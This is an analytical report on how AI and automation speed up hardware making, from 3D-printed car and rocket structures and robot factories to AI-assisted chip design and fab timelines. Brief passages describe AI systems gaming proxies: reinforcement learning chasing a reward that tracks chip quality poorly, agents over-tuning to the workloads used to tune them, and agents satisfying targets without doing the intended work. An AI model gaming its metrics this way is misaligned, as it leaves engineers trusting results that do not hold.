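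The company's main claim about time is that a major late revision delays a project by three weeks instead of the 12 months needed to scrap the old part and make new moulds and stamping tools. Most of the saving therefore comes from printing, and would also apply to a structure that engineers had drawn by hand. The software may also save weeks of engineering, but Davies gives no figure for that.

Aerospace customers still need proof that every structure will perform as expected. In December 2025, Divergent and the aircraft maker Saab announced a 15-foot fuselage that robots had assembled from 26 printed parts. According to *Divergent Is Building a Factory Around 3D Printing*, such methods have less test data than older ones, and the company is working with the US Department of Defense, contractors and NASA on ways to qualify its structures for use.

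Divergent also improves its own production machines. Brian Erhartic, its chief technology officer, says the company made more than 546 design changes to its printer in 20 months. Its latest model, Monolith One, took 28 months to develop. Six were running in June 2026, and the company planned to install 64 more within two years, according to Divergent (2026). Erhartic's engineers designed the printer, so this only resembles a factory that improves itself. Stone reports in *Divergent inaugure une usine de composants pour missiles* that the 64 printers should make about 20,000 missile structures a year and that the plant should create about 1,000 jobs. If so, it will make about 20 structures a year for each worker, so even a highly automated factory will need a lot of human work.

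### LEAP 71's rocket engines

LEAP 71, a company in Dubai, designs rocket engines with a program called Noyron. The company's engineers have written physical formulas, design rules and the limits of 3D printers into the code. Given requirements such as thrust and propellants, the program calculates the shape of the whole engine, including its cooling channels. The company describes Noyron as mainly rule-based, so it is closer to an elaborate spreadsheet than to a language model.

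In June 2024 the company test-fired a printed copper engine with a thrust of about 5 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of half a tonne. It said it had gone from the final specification to manufacture in less than two weeks. The test is good evidence that the rules can produce a working engine. But the two weeks don't include the time engineers spent writing the rules, which the company can reuse for every later engine.

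LEAP 71 says it feeds test data back into Noyron. With a rule-based program, this usually means that an engineer compares the measured temperatures and pressures with the predicted ones and decides which formula to change, so the next engine can benefit from the last one's tests. A surrogate model could be refitted to the same data automatically, though a handful of test firings would provide little training data.

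### Robots on robot production lines

Fanuc, a Japanese maker of industrial robots, has for decades used its own robot arms to build new ones. According to an often-repeated claim from the early 2000s, one of its plants made about 50 robots a day and could run unattended for up to 30 days. The claim does not include the share of the assembly work that robots did, or the number of people who designed the line, supplied the parts and repaired the machines.

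Makers of humanoid robots have mostly announced plans. In March 2025 the American company Figure presented a factory called BotQ, whose first line was meant to make up to 12,000 humanoids a year, and said its own humanoids would work there. Tesla began producing its Optimus humanoid in Fremont, California, in October 2026. The first customers could receive theirs in 2027, according to *Tesla begins humanoid production in California* (Owens, 2026). A production line can make humanoids without any humanoids working on it.

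The staffing plan of another manufacturer, Agility Robotics, gives a rough idea of how much work people will still do. Denain and Rivière (2026) use one of its factories as a reference in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for the research institute Epoch AI. The factory makes an estimated 150 to 500 humanoids a year. The company aims to make 10,000 a year there with a staff of 500, which would be 20 robots per worker. Denain and Rivière note that robot arms already help to make other robots, but they don't estimate what share of the work the arms do.

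### How fast robot production can grow

Growth models in which robots build ever more robots need a starting point, and the Epoch AI figures for 2025 provide one:

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | About 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | About 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robot arms | About 570,000 | About 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | About 33 million | About 3.5 years |
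| Drones | About 16 million | About 2.7 years |

The average doubling time is about three years, but production is growing slowest for robot arms, which do much of the automated work in factories today. Humanoid production is growing fastest, but from a very small base. Denain and Rivière say that most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing because the machines can't yet do much useful work. They consider humanoids' six-month doubling time a poor guide to future growth.

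The supply of parts would also interrupt that trend. An electric motor spins fast but with little turning force (torque), while a robot's knee has to move slowly and lift a heavy load. A reducer is a set of gears between the motor and the joint that lowers the speed and raises the torque. Robots need precise reducers because any looseness in the gears makes the limb miss its target.

A typical humanoid contains 20 to 40 reducers of several types. A simple one needs six precision planetary reducers and four cycloidal reducers. Factories make about 3 million of the first type and 2 million of the second a year, enough for at most about 500,000 humanoids, roughly 30 times current output. If humanoid production kept doubling every six months, it would reach that limit after about five doublings, or two and a half years.

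The real limit may be lower, because the calculation assigns every reducer in the world to humanoids, and other machines need them too. A robot with skilful hands could also need three times as many. But reducers are much easier to make than computer chips. Denain and Rivière expect reducer output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030, and think it could grow 10 to 30 times if demand for robots surged.

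More reducers would not help without factories to use them. A company has to construct the building, install and adjust the equipment, work out the process and train the staff. This usually takes 10 to 12 months in China, though the fastest projects take 6 to 9, and two years or more in most Western countries. Converting an existing American car plant can take 6 to 10 months. Until the new line starts, output can't rise much above what existing lines can make. Making 10 million humanoids a year would require about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, with some 40,000 people to build the factories and another 40,000 to 120,000 to run them.

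Denain and Rivière expect that if demand surged at the end of 2027, the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. They assume people run the expansion and robots do not speed it up. Capable humanoids could shorten these times by helping to build factories and make parts, but only after the first few waves of production had put enough of them to work.

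### Where people still join the steps

In real factories, the most automated step is going from a proposed design to building it. Divergent's software can send a finished design to the printers and robots without anyone making special tools, although engineers set the requirements and customers choose among trade-offs. At companies that make robots, machines do part of the building, but people design both the robot and the production line.

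Using test results to propose the next design still depends mainly on people. Brodbeck and colleagues could automate this step because each crawler took a few seconds to test and its cubes could be reused. A crash test destroys an expensive structure and yields a single result, so a learned system has little data to learn from and an engineer has plenty of time to study the result.

Customers need proof that a part works, which also discourages automatic redesign. Davies reports that tests on Divergent's first printed units can count as validation of the production part if the design does not change afterwards. If software altered the design after every test, the company might have to repeat the earlier tests, which could take more time than the better design saved.

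## AI in the design of production chips

Design tools can estimate a circuit's size, speed and power before tape-out, so a learned system can try thousands of designs without waiting for a fab. Google, OpenAI and AMD have all put AI-proposed changes into chips that they have made or sent for manufacture. MLSysBook, an open online textbook, distinguishes the quality of the resulting chip from the engineering effort it took, but company announcements often cover only one of these.

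### How AlphaChip arranges a chip

Google's AlphaChip performs one step of chip layout, placing the macros, which are large ready-made parts such as memories. A section of a chip can contain hundreds of macros and millions of standard cells, the small ready-made circuits that do basic logic. Designers must position the macros so that the wires stay short and everything else fits. *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2021) describes Google's method.

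The method treats placement as a game in which each move places one macro. A neural network takes in which parts connect to which, where the earlier macros are, and which macro comes next. It gives every free square of a grid a probability, and the software uses these probabilities to pick a square. After the last macro, a conventional program spreads groups of standard cells over the remaining space. Only then does the software calculate a reward:

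R = −(W + λC + γD)

W is the estimated wire length. For each set of connected parts, the software adds the width and height of the smallest rectangle that encloses them. C is congestion, or how far the wires needed in an area exceed the room for them, and D is density, or how tightly parts are packed. The weights λ and γ set how much congestion and density count relative to wire length.

If both weights are 0.5, a layout with W = 0.10, C = 0.90 and D = 0.55 has a reward of −0.825. A second layout with W = 0.12, C = 0.70 and the same density has a higher reward, −0.745, despite its longer wires. Over many games, training makes the network more likely to repeat moves that led to high rewards, a method called reinforcement learning. Google also pre-trained the network on blocks from its earlier chips, so that it would not start each new block untrained.

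The reward is a proxy for what designers want, which is a fast chip that uses little power. Full layout tools can take many hours to estimate speed and power, too long for a training run that needs thousands of layouts. If the reward doesn't closely track the quality of the finished circuit, AlphaChip can learn to earn high rewards and still produce mediocre layouts.

### The dispute over AlphaChip

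Mirhoseini and colleagues reported that their method produced layouts in under six hours that matched or beat those of human designers in power, performance and area. According to Tom's Hardware's *Silicon is starting to design silicon*, Google DeepMind said in 2024 that Google had used AlphaChip in the previous three generations of its own AI chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs). People still designed the architecture of those chips.

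Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) tested the method in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*. They used Google's public code, rebuilt the missing parts, and ran it on publicly available designs. Simulated annealing, a decades-old method that makes random changes and accepts fewer bad ones over time, often achieved a better reward. A commercial tool often produced better finished layouts. They also found that the reward was only weakly related to some of the final measurements.

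Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher at Synopsys, which sells design software, argued in *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* (2024) that Google's 2021 paper left out the data and details that others would need to reproduce it. He also argued that the paper's comparisons with human designers and older software were too weak to support its claims.

Goldie, Mirhoseini and Jeff Dean replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) that Cheng and colleagues had skipped the pre-training, stopped training too early, and used half as many graphics processors and a twentieth as many of the processes that generate practice games. They also objected that the test circuits used older manufacturing technology than TPUs do.

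The complaint about pre-training is serious, because the method is supposed to improve with experience. But Google had pre-trained it on confidential TPU blocks, so Cheng and colleagues could not have repeated that step. Google later released a pre-trained network but not the TPU blocks, so outsiders still can't run simulated annealing or a commercial tool on those blocks and compare the results. Google's repeated use of AlphaChip is good evidence that its engineers find it useful, but not that it beats the best alternative or that it made any TPU arrive sooner.

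In December 2025, Goldie and Mirhoseini launched Ricursive Intelligence to automate every stage of chip design. The company announced $35 million in funding at a valuation of $750 million (Ricursive Intelligence, 2025). The announcement reported no chip, but described a plan to create a loop in which AI designs chips that are then used to train better AI.

Google has also used a language model to change a TPU's circuits. Its AlphaEvolve system, announced in May 2025, proposes changes to computer code, scores them automatically and builds on the best ones. It removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit for matrix multiplication, and Google added the change to a forthcoming TPU after checking that the circuit still worked. According to Google DeepMind's technical report on AlphaEvolve, the conventional synthesis software, which turns RTL into logic gates, had independently found the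 same saving. A language model can therefore make a correct change to a heavily optimised circuit, but the finished chip might have been just as good without AlphaEvolve.

### Smaller arithmetic units in Jalapeño

OpenAI developed its first chip, Jalapeño, with the chip company Broadcom. The chip is for inference, which means running trained AI models. In a blog post from late 2026, OpenAI says its engineers began using the o3-mini model on the design in early 2025.

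The models worked on the vector unit, which performs many calculations in parallel, and the matrix unit, which does the multiplications that language models depend on. They tried different logic for adders and multipliers, and different ways to divide a calculation into pipeline stages, the steps that let a circuit start one calculation before it has finished the last. Some of these changes let circuits share hardware or store fewer intermediate results. One redesigned multiplier used about 15% less cell area and finished in one clock cycle instead of two. A redesigned adder also used about 15% less cell area but still took two cycles.

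The team estimates that the models' changes reduced the area of standard cells by about 13% in the vector unit and about 10% in the matrix unit. It describes the changes as "silicon proven", so the circuits evidently work in real chips. The percentages are still estimates, because OpenAI has not reported making a Jalapeño without the changes for comparison.

At the Hot Chips conference in August 2026, OpenAI had given a smaller figure, 8%, for what seems to be the same vector unit, and the same 10% for the matrix unit. The earlier number may describe the whole area of the unit, including memory and gaps, while the later one covers only standard cells. If cells filled 60% of the vector unit, for example, a 13% cut in cell area would shrink the unit by about 8%. OpenAI hasn't explained the difference, and it may instead have included more changes in the later figure.

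Tom's Hardware also reports gains for single circuits from the same conference, including 56% for one multiplier, 21% for a circuit that multiplies and adds low-precision numbers, and 10% for an accumulator, which keeps a running total. The gains shrink as the part measured gets larger. Hardwareluxx's *KI optimiert KI-Chips* notes that the savings of 13% and 10% apply to individual logic blocks, not to the whole chip. If the matrix units covered 30% of a chip and the vector units 10%, and cells filled both completely, those savings would free only 4.3% of the chip. Designers can use this modest gain in area for more arithmetic units.

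### Nine months to tape-out

OpenAI credits AI with helping its team take the Jalapeño chip from initial design to tape-out in nine months (*Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference*, 2026). Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, told Tom's Hardware that this usually takes roughly 18 months to two years, often with some existing designs to build on (*‘This is how AI should be used’*). OpenAI's team had no code to start from.

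The published dates do not all agree. Ho said in the interview that the work began "back in November 2025", whereas OpenAI's blog post says the models were helping by early 2025. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, a report by the research firm SemiAnalysis, date the tape-out itself to November 2025. Their account and OpenAI's fit together:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | OpenAI starts hiring the team and working on the design |
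| Early 2025 | Engineers begin using o3-mini |
| November 2025 | Tape-out |
| May 2026 | First chips come online |
| June 2026 | OpenAI unveils the chip, with samples running in its laboratory |
| August 2026 | A revised version is in the fab |
| End of 2026 | OpenAI plans to start using the chip |

Nine months before November 2025 is February 2025, the date in the blog post. If the design had started in November 2025, nine months of work would have ended in August 2026, two months after OpenAI showed working samples. Ho most likely gave the tape-out date by mistake or was thinking of a later stage of the work. OpenAI's own post, which is the better source, names the first model as o3-mini, while Hardwareluxx names GPT-4o.

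The nine months also exclude the first part of the project. Shan and colleagues count about 16 months from the first hiring to tape-out. Tom's Hardware measures the nine months from the first RTL code, but Ho did not say exactly where his usual 18 to 24 months begin. If Ho's figure also starts at the first RTL code, OpenAI saved 9 to 15 months. If it includes hiring and early architecture, it should be compared with the 16 months, and OpenAI saved 2 to 8 months. OpenAI (2026) made the claim sound larger with a summary line that gave nine months for "design to production". In the text below that line, the nine months end at tape-out, and Shan and colleagues expect most of the production at the end of 2027.

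Factors other than AI also contributed to the speed. Ho said the team made "pragmatic trade-offs" and avoided difficult features such as stacked chips. Broadcom, which has long made custom chips, handled the silicon implementation. Shan and colleagues credit a large budget and a very strong team as well as AI. Nobody can say how many months the models saved, because there is no similar team that worked without AI to compare against. Ho would not promise that the next chip would take nine months, only that AI would speed up its development.

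A fast tape-out can also leave improvements for a later revision. Jalapeño's B0 revision reportedly improves performance per watt by up to 25% over the first version, A0. That figure was probably a prediction, because B0 was still in the fab when Shan and colleagues reported it. Tom's Hardware says the gain is closer to that of a new generation than a revision, and suggests that the A0 team may have overlooked something. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether people or AI models were responsible for any oversight.

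A0 already does 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt at peak throughput as Nvidia's Blackwell systems, according to OpenAI's measurements on three publicly available language models. SemiAnalysis watched some of the tests in person, but OpenAI supplied all the numbers. Shan and colleagues consider Nvidia's newer Rubin chip a fairer benchmark, and in their comparison Jalapeño also produced more output per watt than Rubin did in its published results. Most of this advantage probably comes from the architecture, which people designed to move less data around the chip.

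OpenAI's models also write kernels, the small programs that carry out individual calculations on the chip. For selected parts of one language model, AI-written kernels ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as expert-written ones. The new kernels don't require a new chip, so OpenAI can use them as soon as they pass their tests.

Jalapeño is only part of an AI feedback loop. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) reports that it isn't designed for training new models, for which OpenAI still depends on Nvidia and other suppliers. Jalapeño could still help with training indirectly, by taking over inference from chips that can do both.

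### Changes to AMD's processors

OpenAI's work with AMD tests whether its models can improve circuits that AMD's engineers have refined for years. OpenAI reports gains of up to 14% in power, performance and area (PPA) over "heavily optimized baselines" in the design of AMD's flagship graphics processor (GPU), a type of chip used to train and run AI models. A model rewrote the RTL, then used Synopsys tools to verify that each block still behaved the same way and measure the effect on PPA. AMD also verified single-digit gains in important blocks of its next flagship general-purpose processor (CPU).

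OpenAI describes the GPU gains as "roughly a year of progress" in less than five months. If the same gains would normally take a year, the work went at least 2.4 times as fast as usual. But neither company has published AMD's usual rate of progress on these blocks, or how many engineers and how much computing power the project used.

The 14% is equally hard to interpret because OpenAI doesn't say how it combined the three quantities in PPA. The best block might be 14% smaller at the same speed and power, or 14% better on a formula that weighs all three. "Up to" also means the other blocks gained less, perhaps much less. The companies have not named the GPU or reported any measurements from finished chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA*, they also have not disclosed which AI models they used.

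Asianet Newsable's *Why Is AMD Stock Rising Overnight?* reports that AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, publicly praised the chip-design results. Her praise adds little independent evidence, because both AMD and OpenAI benefit from good news. OpenAI (2025) announced that it would buy large numbers of AMD's GPUs, and that AMD had granted it the right to acquire up to 160 million AMD shares, partly on condition that AMD's share price reaches certain targets.

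AMD's engineering decisions are more convincing evidence. The company included some of the changes in a design it recently sent for manufacture and added others to the files for future products. A faulty circuit could be very expensive and cause long delays, so AMD's engineers must have trusted these changes. Their decisions support the claim that the models produce usable improvements, but don't show how large those improvements are.

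### The RISC-V test

OpenAI compared its models under fixed conditions by testing them on two small processors with public designs, PicoRV32 and Ibex. Both use RISC-V, an open standard for the instructions that a processor executes. In one task, each model received the existing RTL and had to make the processor execute more instructions per second. In the other, it received written requirements and templates for connecting the processor to the rest of the system, and had to design the processor's internals.

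The score depends on how many instructions the design completes in each clock cycle and how many cycles it can run per second. A design that completes 0.5 instructions per cycle at 400 megahertz executes 200 million a second. Another might complete 0.8 per cycle but need a slower clock of 300 megahertz. It would still score higher, because it would execute 240 million a second.

OpenAI ran every design in simulation and gave zero to any that produced a wrong output or used more than 16 times the original area. It measured the rest on programs the models had not seen, so that they could not tune a processor to the test programs. It took the geometric mean of instructions per cycle over these programs, which keeps one unusually good result from dominating, and multiplied that mean by an estimated clock speed. The best design found for each processor got a score of 1.0.

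The full evaluation had 9,881 scored runs. With about 112,000 tokens (pieces of text) per run, GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest average score on both processors. The newer GPT-6.1 Sol also beat GPT-5.6 Sol on both. These averages include failed designs, so a model could not score well by producing one excellent processor and many broken ones.

All five models scored higher when they designed a processor from written requirements than when they improved an existing one. OpenAI attributes this to features in the original processors that the new designs could omit, such as extra instructions and performance counters. These take up space and effort but do little for speed on the test programs, so the higher scores don't necessarily mean that AI designs better with more freedom.

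OpenAI says the test would be closer to real chip design if it required those features, set a tighter limit on area and checked timing after physical synthesis, which takes the positions of the circuits into account. The limit of 16 times the original area is very loose, given that AMD's engineers were pleased with a change of a few per cent. The scores also don't show how the models compare with people, because the maximum of 1.0 is only the best result OpenAI observed. The results are evidence of progress from one model to the next on small processors, but they are little help in predicting how soon a model could design a GPU.

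### Nvidia's view of its own tools

Nvidia has used AI for parts of chip design for years. *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips* summarises a talk on these tools by the company's chief scientist, Bill Dally, who is cautious about what they can do.

Each time Nvidia adopts a new manufacturing process, it has to redesign 2,500 to 3,000 standard cells. This used to take eight engineers about ten months. A system called NVCell now does it overnight on one GPU. One part of NVCell proposes layouts, and another, trained by reinforcement learning, fixes violations of the manufacturing rules, such as wires that are too close together. The second part receives a reward for each violation it removes and a small penalty for each step, so it learns to fix a layout in few steps. NVCell's layouts match or beat human layouts in area, power and speed.

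Another system, PrefixRL, designs arithmetic circuits. Its 64-bit adder takes up 25% less area than an equivalent adder made with standard design tools. Dally called its circuits "bizarre" and said they were 20% to 30% better than human designs. Nvidia also trained language models on its internal documents and the RTL code of its past GPUs. The models answer engineers' questions, write short pieces of code and summarise bug reports.

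NVCell replaces about 80 months of one engineer's work, but it shortens a GPU project by ten months only if the rest of the project had to wait for the cells. Verification, which confirms that the finished design behaves as intended, is the longest stage, and Nvidia is still trying to speed it up. Dally said that designing a whole GPU from a single request is still a long way off.

### Architect Labs' claim of a chip designed by AI

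Architect Labs, a startup in Palo Alto, says it has automated nearly every step from specification to working design. In August 2026 it presented Redwood, an AI inference chip for robots and drones. According to the abstract of *Redwood* (2026), two human architects wrote a high-level specification, and the company's AI system then produced the RTL, tests, formal proofs and software in under two weeks. When the architects changed the specification, the system delivered a newly tested version in less than 48 hours.

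The Redwood design has not yet been made into a chip of its own and runs on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. FPGAs are useful for testing but slower than a chip made for one design. *ИИ сам спроектировал чип для ИИ* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, gives the measurements behind the company's claim that Redwood beats Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots, when both run the same language model.

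| Design | Tokens per second | Clock speed | Power | Kind of result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood on an FPGA | 12.1 | 250 MHz | Not given | Measured |
| Jetson Orin Nano | 28 | 1,020 MHz | 2.59 W | Measured |
| Redwood as an 8-nanometre Samsung chip | 49 | Not given | 1.335 W | Projected |

The projected chip would be 1.75 times as fast as the Jetson and use about half the power, which gives the advertised 3.4 times the performance per watt. To reach 49 tokens per second, it would have to run about four times as fast as the FPGA version. If speed is proportional to clock frequency, that requires about 1,010 MHz, close to the Jetson's clock. This is plausible for a custom chip, but only if the memory can also deliver data four times as fast. Buntz (2026), in *Startup Architect Labs says its AI-designed chip beats NVIDIA’s Jetson Orin Nano*, reports that Nvidia has announced a faster successor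 for the first half of 2027, so Redwood may have to compete with a faster Nvidia product by the time it goes on sale.

The company also ran a language model on Redwood to look for improvements to Redwood's own design. The company calls this an early step towards recursive self-improvement. The model found some possible improvements to timing and kernels, but it was one tool inside a larger AI system, and another chip could have done everything Redwood did.

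Architect Labs gave its agents more freedom on its next design, a general-purpose processor called Frostbite. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims* describes how the agents read papers, chose an unusual way of organising computation and wrote a precise specification. They then tried 58 ideas for improving the design and kept 37. People chose the workloads that the processor had to run well.

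In simulation, Frostbite delivered 4.59 times the performance per watt of a conventional processor core that the company says it can't name for legal reasons. The advantage was 6.02 times on the 10 workloads the agents used to tune the design, but 3.83 times on 15 others the company held back, and 1.15 times on the worst of those. The drop shows why OpenAI kept its test programs hidden from its models. Frostbite's lead on the held-back workloads is still large, but the comparison core is a simple type, and the company hasn't yet tested Frostbite against the more complex cores used in fast computers.

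Architect Labs has good evidence that AI can turn a specification into a design that works on an FPGA. If its account is accurate, that is an impressive result for two weeks. Other small projects offer similar evidence. Hsu's *From Natural Language to a 1.55 GHz Verified GDS on ASAP7* describes a language-model agent that took a simple RISC-V processor from RTL to a finished layout on a single workstation. None of this yet shows that an AI-designed chip, once manufactured, can compete with a commercial one.

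### Where automatic checks work and where they are weak

Software called an equivalence checker can often use logic to prove that a small change to a circuit never alters its output, without testing every input. A multiplier that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and testing them all at a billion a second would take nearly 600 years. A learned system can propose strange designs freely because the checker rejects any that change the output.

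A chip-design program can also get estimates of speed and area quickly, so it can learn from many attempts. Frostbite's agents used a software model that ran about 200 times as fast as a simulation of the RTL. Shan and colleagues say OpenAI's simulator for Jalapeño is accurate to within 5% of the real hardware. By contrast, a robot that crushes plastic shells has to wait for a printer to make each shell before it can learn from it.

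But an equivalence checker needs a trusted original to compare the new circuit against. The AMD and Jalapeño changes had one, because the models rewrote circuits that already worked. A processor designed from written requirements has no original, so engineers must test whether it does what they intended. They measure progress partly by coverage, the share of the code and of the situations they listed for testing that the tests have reached. *Synopsys showcases NVIDIA collaboration*, a vendor's account in Silicon Semiconductor, calls reaching full coverage one of the most significant bottlenecks in verification.

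Every block of Redwood reached 95% coverage, but the remaining 5% may contain the rare cases where bugs survive. Even 100% coverage would show only that the tests had reached every listed situation, not that the list was complete or that the expected answers were right. The risk of missing a bug grows if the same AI system writes both the design and the tests, because it can misunderstand the specification the same way in both.

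One remedy is to write the specification in a form that a computer can check. Architect Labs did this for Frostbite and says it prevents many bugs and makes it harder for agents to satisfy a target without doing the intended work. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes a smaller project in which one person directing a group of AI agents took a design with formal proofs to tape-out in five weeks. Earlier systems with comparable proofs took expert teams years. A proof still can't show that the specification describes the right thing.

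Power estimates are another weak point. Frostbite's early software model was off by nearly 250% at worst before an automatic process brought it within 5% of the estimate from the circuit design. If the agents had kept using the first version, they would have accepted bad ideas and dropped good ones. Even the corrected model has been checked only against another calculation, because no Frostbite chip exists to measure. The design's clock speed also fell, from 800 megahertz in early synthesis to 500 in the final layout, once the software had to account for actual component positions and wiring.

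For these reasons, companies still rely on established tools before tape-out. Ho said OpenAI used the standard software to approve Jalapeño's timing and signals because there is "no real alternative today". OpenAI now wants its models to learn directly from such tools. In September, Synopsys (2026) announced a multi-year agreement with OpenAI to develop GPT-Synopsys, a model trained to use Synopsys software as an expert engineer would. Engineers would give it a goal, such as lower power, and it would run the tools, interpret the results and change the design until it had a design for them to review. Synopsys says early work with leading chip companies is under way. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Synopsys partner to build "GPT-Synopsys" for autonomous chip design* notes that the companies gave no release date or price.

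## From finished design to working chips: production times and plant automation

After tape-out, a chip's progress depends on factories, and most of the remaining steps have to happen in order. OpenAI designed Jalapeño in nine months, which is less than half the time between the chip's first code and its first planned use.

### After tape-out

Manufacturing begins with photomasks, the patterned plates that a lithography machine uses to project each layer of the circuit onto a wafer. If a layer is too fine to print in one exposure, mask makers split it across several masks. Each mask also carries tiny extra shapes that help the pattern print correctly. Customers wait longer for samples because there are more masks and each one takes longer to make, according to Aki Fujimura, chief executive of the mask-software company D2S, quoted in Semiconductor Engineering.

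The fab then coats, exposes and etches the wafer repeatedly until every layer is in place, which takes weeks or months, according to EmbeddedRelated. Smaller transistors and extra layers tend to lengthen this stage. Final assembly and testing can add another 4 to 8 weeks, according to the Electronic Components Industry Association (ECIA). Jalapeño took about six months to go from tape-out to the first working samples.

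The time needed for bring-up and revision varies far more. In a bad case described by SemiAnalysis, Intel's Ice Lake server processor needed many revisions before it worked fully. The table compares it with Jalapeño, whose later dates are still plans or forecasts.

| Interval | Ice Lake | Jalapeño |
|---|---|---|
| Masks, wafers and packaging, up to the first working samples | Most of 2018 (estimated) | 6 months |
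| First samples to launch or first use | 28 months | About 7 months (planned) |
| Launch or first use to large volumes | 3 to 8 months | About 12 months (forecast) |

Jalapeño's seven months have to cover bring-up, a revision, the first production batches and installation in a data centre.

A revision needs at least some new masks and another pass through the fab and packaging. If that takes five months, a checking tool that prevents one revision saves more time than cutting Jalapeño's nine-month design time in half. AI may therefore shorten a chip project more by finding mistakes before tape-out than by speeding up the design work.

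### How much faster design would save

Jalapeño's dates put first use 13 months after tape-out and the bulk of production about 25 months after it. The next table adds these intervals to two design times, OpenAI's nine months and the 18 months that Ho gave as the low end of the usual range.

| Design time | End point | Total | If design time halves | If design takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
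| 9 months | First use | 22 months | 17.5 months (20% less) | 13 months (41% less) |
| 9 months | Bulk of production | 34 months | 29.5 months (13% less) | 25 months (26% less) |
| 18 months | First use | 31 months | 22 months (29% less) | 13 months (58% less) |
| 18 months | Bulk of production | 43 months | 34 months (21% less) | 25 months (42% less) |

By Amdahl's law, even if design were instant, the 18-month project would reach first use only 2.4 times as fast and the bulk of production only 1.7 times as fast. The second figure matters more for an AI feedback loop, which needs chips in large numbers. A chip with Ice Lake's problems would speed up by a smaller factor.

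Faster design also has a benefit not shown in the table: a team that needs two months instead of 18 can start later, when it knows more about the AI models the chip will run. But the team still has to reserve manufacturing capacity long in advance, and might have to do so before it has a design. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the world's largest contract chipmaker, says it now starts working with customers at least two to three years ahead, according to remarks reposted by SemiWiki.

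### New fabs and new processes

If existing fabs are full, making more chips requires building more fabs. VerWey (2021), in *No Permits, No Fabs*, found that about 635 fabs built on new sites between 1990 and 2020 took an average of 682 days from the start of construction to the start of production. In the last decade of that period, the average was 642 days in Taiwan and 918 in the United States. These figures exclude the time needed for permits.

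Exyte, an engineering company that builds fabs, puts the total time, including permits and design, at 38 months in the United States and 34 in Europe, according to Semiconductor Digest, which also reports that one very large fab in Taiwan took about 20 months. In Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much*, Exyte attributes the American delay to slow permits and to construction sites that don't run around the clock. Robots that could work through the night might speed up construction but not permits.

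Production also starts slowly. In TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive C.C. Wei said that a fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to ramp up, with "no shortcuts". TSMC had completed construction of its second Arizona fab by April 2026 and was installing tools in October. It plans to begin volume production there in the third quarter of 2027, at least 15 months after the building was ready. A finished building still has to be equipped, and a large fab may hold 2,000 machines, each with dozens of connections for power, gases, water and waste.

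Elon Musk's proposed Terafab would test whether a newcomer can move faster. Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC’s A.I. Demand Surges* (2026) reports that Musk wants a first test chip in May or June 2027 and volume production in the second half of 2028, though he admits the schedule is very uncertain. TSMC has discussed working with Terafab, so if the project meets these dates, it may have done so with an experienced partner's help.

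New manufacturing processes take even longer. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said that it now takes five to seven years to develop a process such as A14, the company's next one, build the capacity and ramp up production. TSMC plans volume production of A14 in 2028, but customers were already taping out designs for it in July 2026. Because customers design their chips while TSMC finishes the process, faster design would not bring the first A14 products forward. Faster experiments might, because process engineers have to test and adjust a long sequence of steps that affect one another.

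### What AI adds inside a fab

Fabs have moved wafers automatically for decades. Vehicles on ceiling tracks carry sealed boxes of wafers between machines, and conventional software routes each box. A machine-learning system adds predictions about the machines and wafers, and engineers or other software can use these predictions to make decisions.

One use of learned models is tuning recipes, the settings a machine uses for each process step. An etching machine drifts as residue builds up inside it, so the same settings slowly produce a different result. Conventional control software applies a simple formula to measurements of recent wafers to adjust the settings for the next ones. A learned model can also use the machine's many sensor readings and detect combinations of changes that the formula misses. Finding a new recipe is harder than correcting an old one. In Lam Research's simulated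 etching task, algorithms did well at finding recipes only after an engineer had narrowed the search.

Models can also predict measurements. Measuring every wafer after every step would take too long, so fabs measure a sample. A model trained on sensor readings and past measurements can estimate properties of the unmeasured wafers, such as the thickness of a film. If the estimated value is out of range, the fab can pull the wafer out before processing it for weeks more. The model is least reliable when something new goes wrong, because the training data contain no example of that fault.

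A trained model sorts microscope images of defects into types such as scratches, particles and broken lines. It can also check whether the faulty wafers went through the same machines, which helps engineers find the cause sooner.

Software also has to calculate the shapes on the masks. Light spreads as it passes the edges of a pattern, so a square on the mask prints as a rounded blob. The software distorts the mask until a simulation predicts the right shape on the wafer, and repeats this for billions of features. A learned model can supply a good first guess or replace part of the simulation. Nvidia announced in March 2024 that TSMC was putting Nvidia's cuLitho software into production for this work. Most of the gain comes from running the calculation on GPUs, so AI hardware is helping to make more AI hardware even where no learned model is involved.

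None of this necessarily gets a wafer out of the fab sooner, because wafers spend most of their time there waiting. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, with one machine and random arrivals, the average wait is:

wait = t × u / (1 − u)

Here t is the average processing time and u is the share of time the machine is busy. If each batch takes an hour, the average wait is four hours for a machine that is busy 80% of the time and nine hours for one that is busy 90% of the time. A real fab is more complicated, but the trade-off is the same. Running the machines less would speed up every wafer, but the fab would make fewer of them. During a shortage, a fab is likely to use any time that AI saves to process more wafers, which increases supply but doesn't reduce the time it takes to make each chip.

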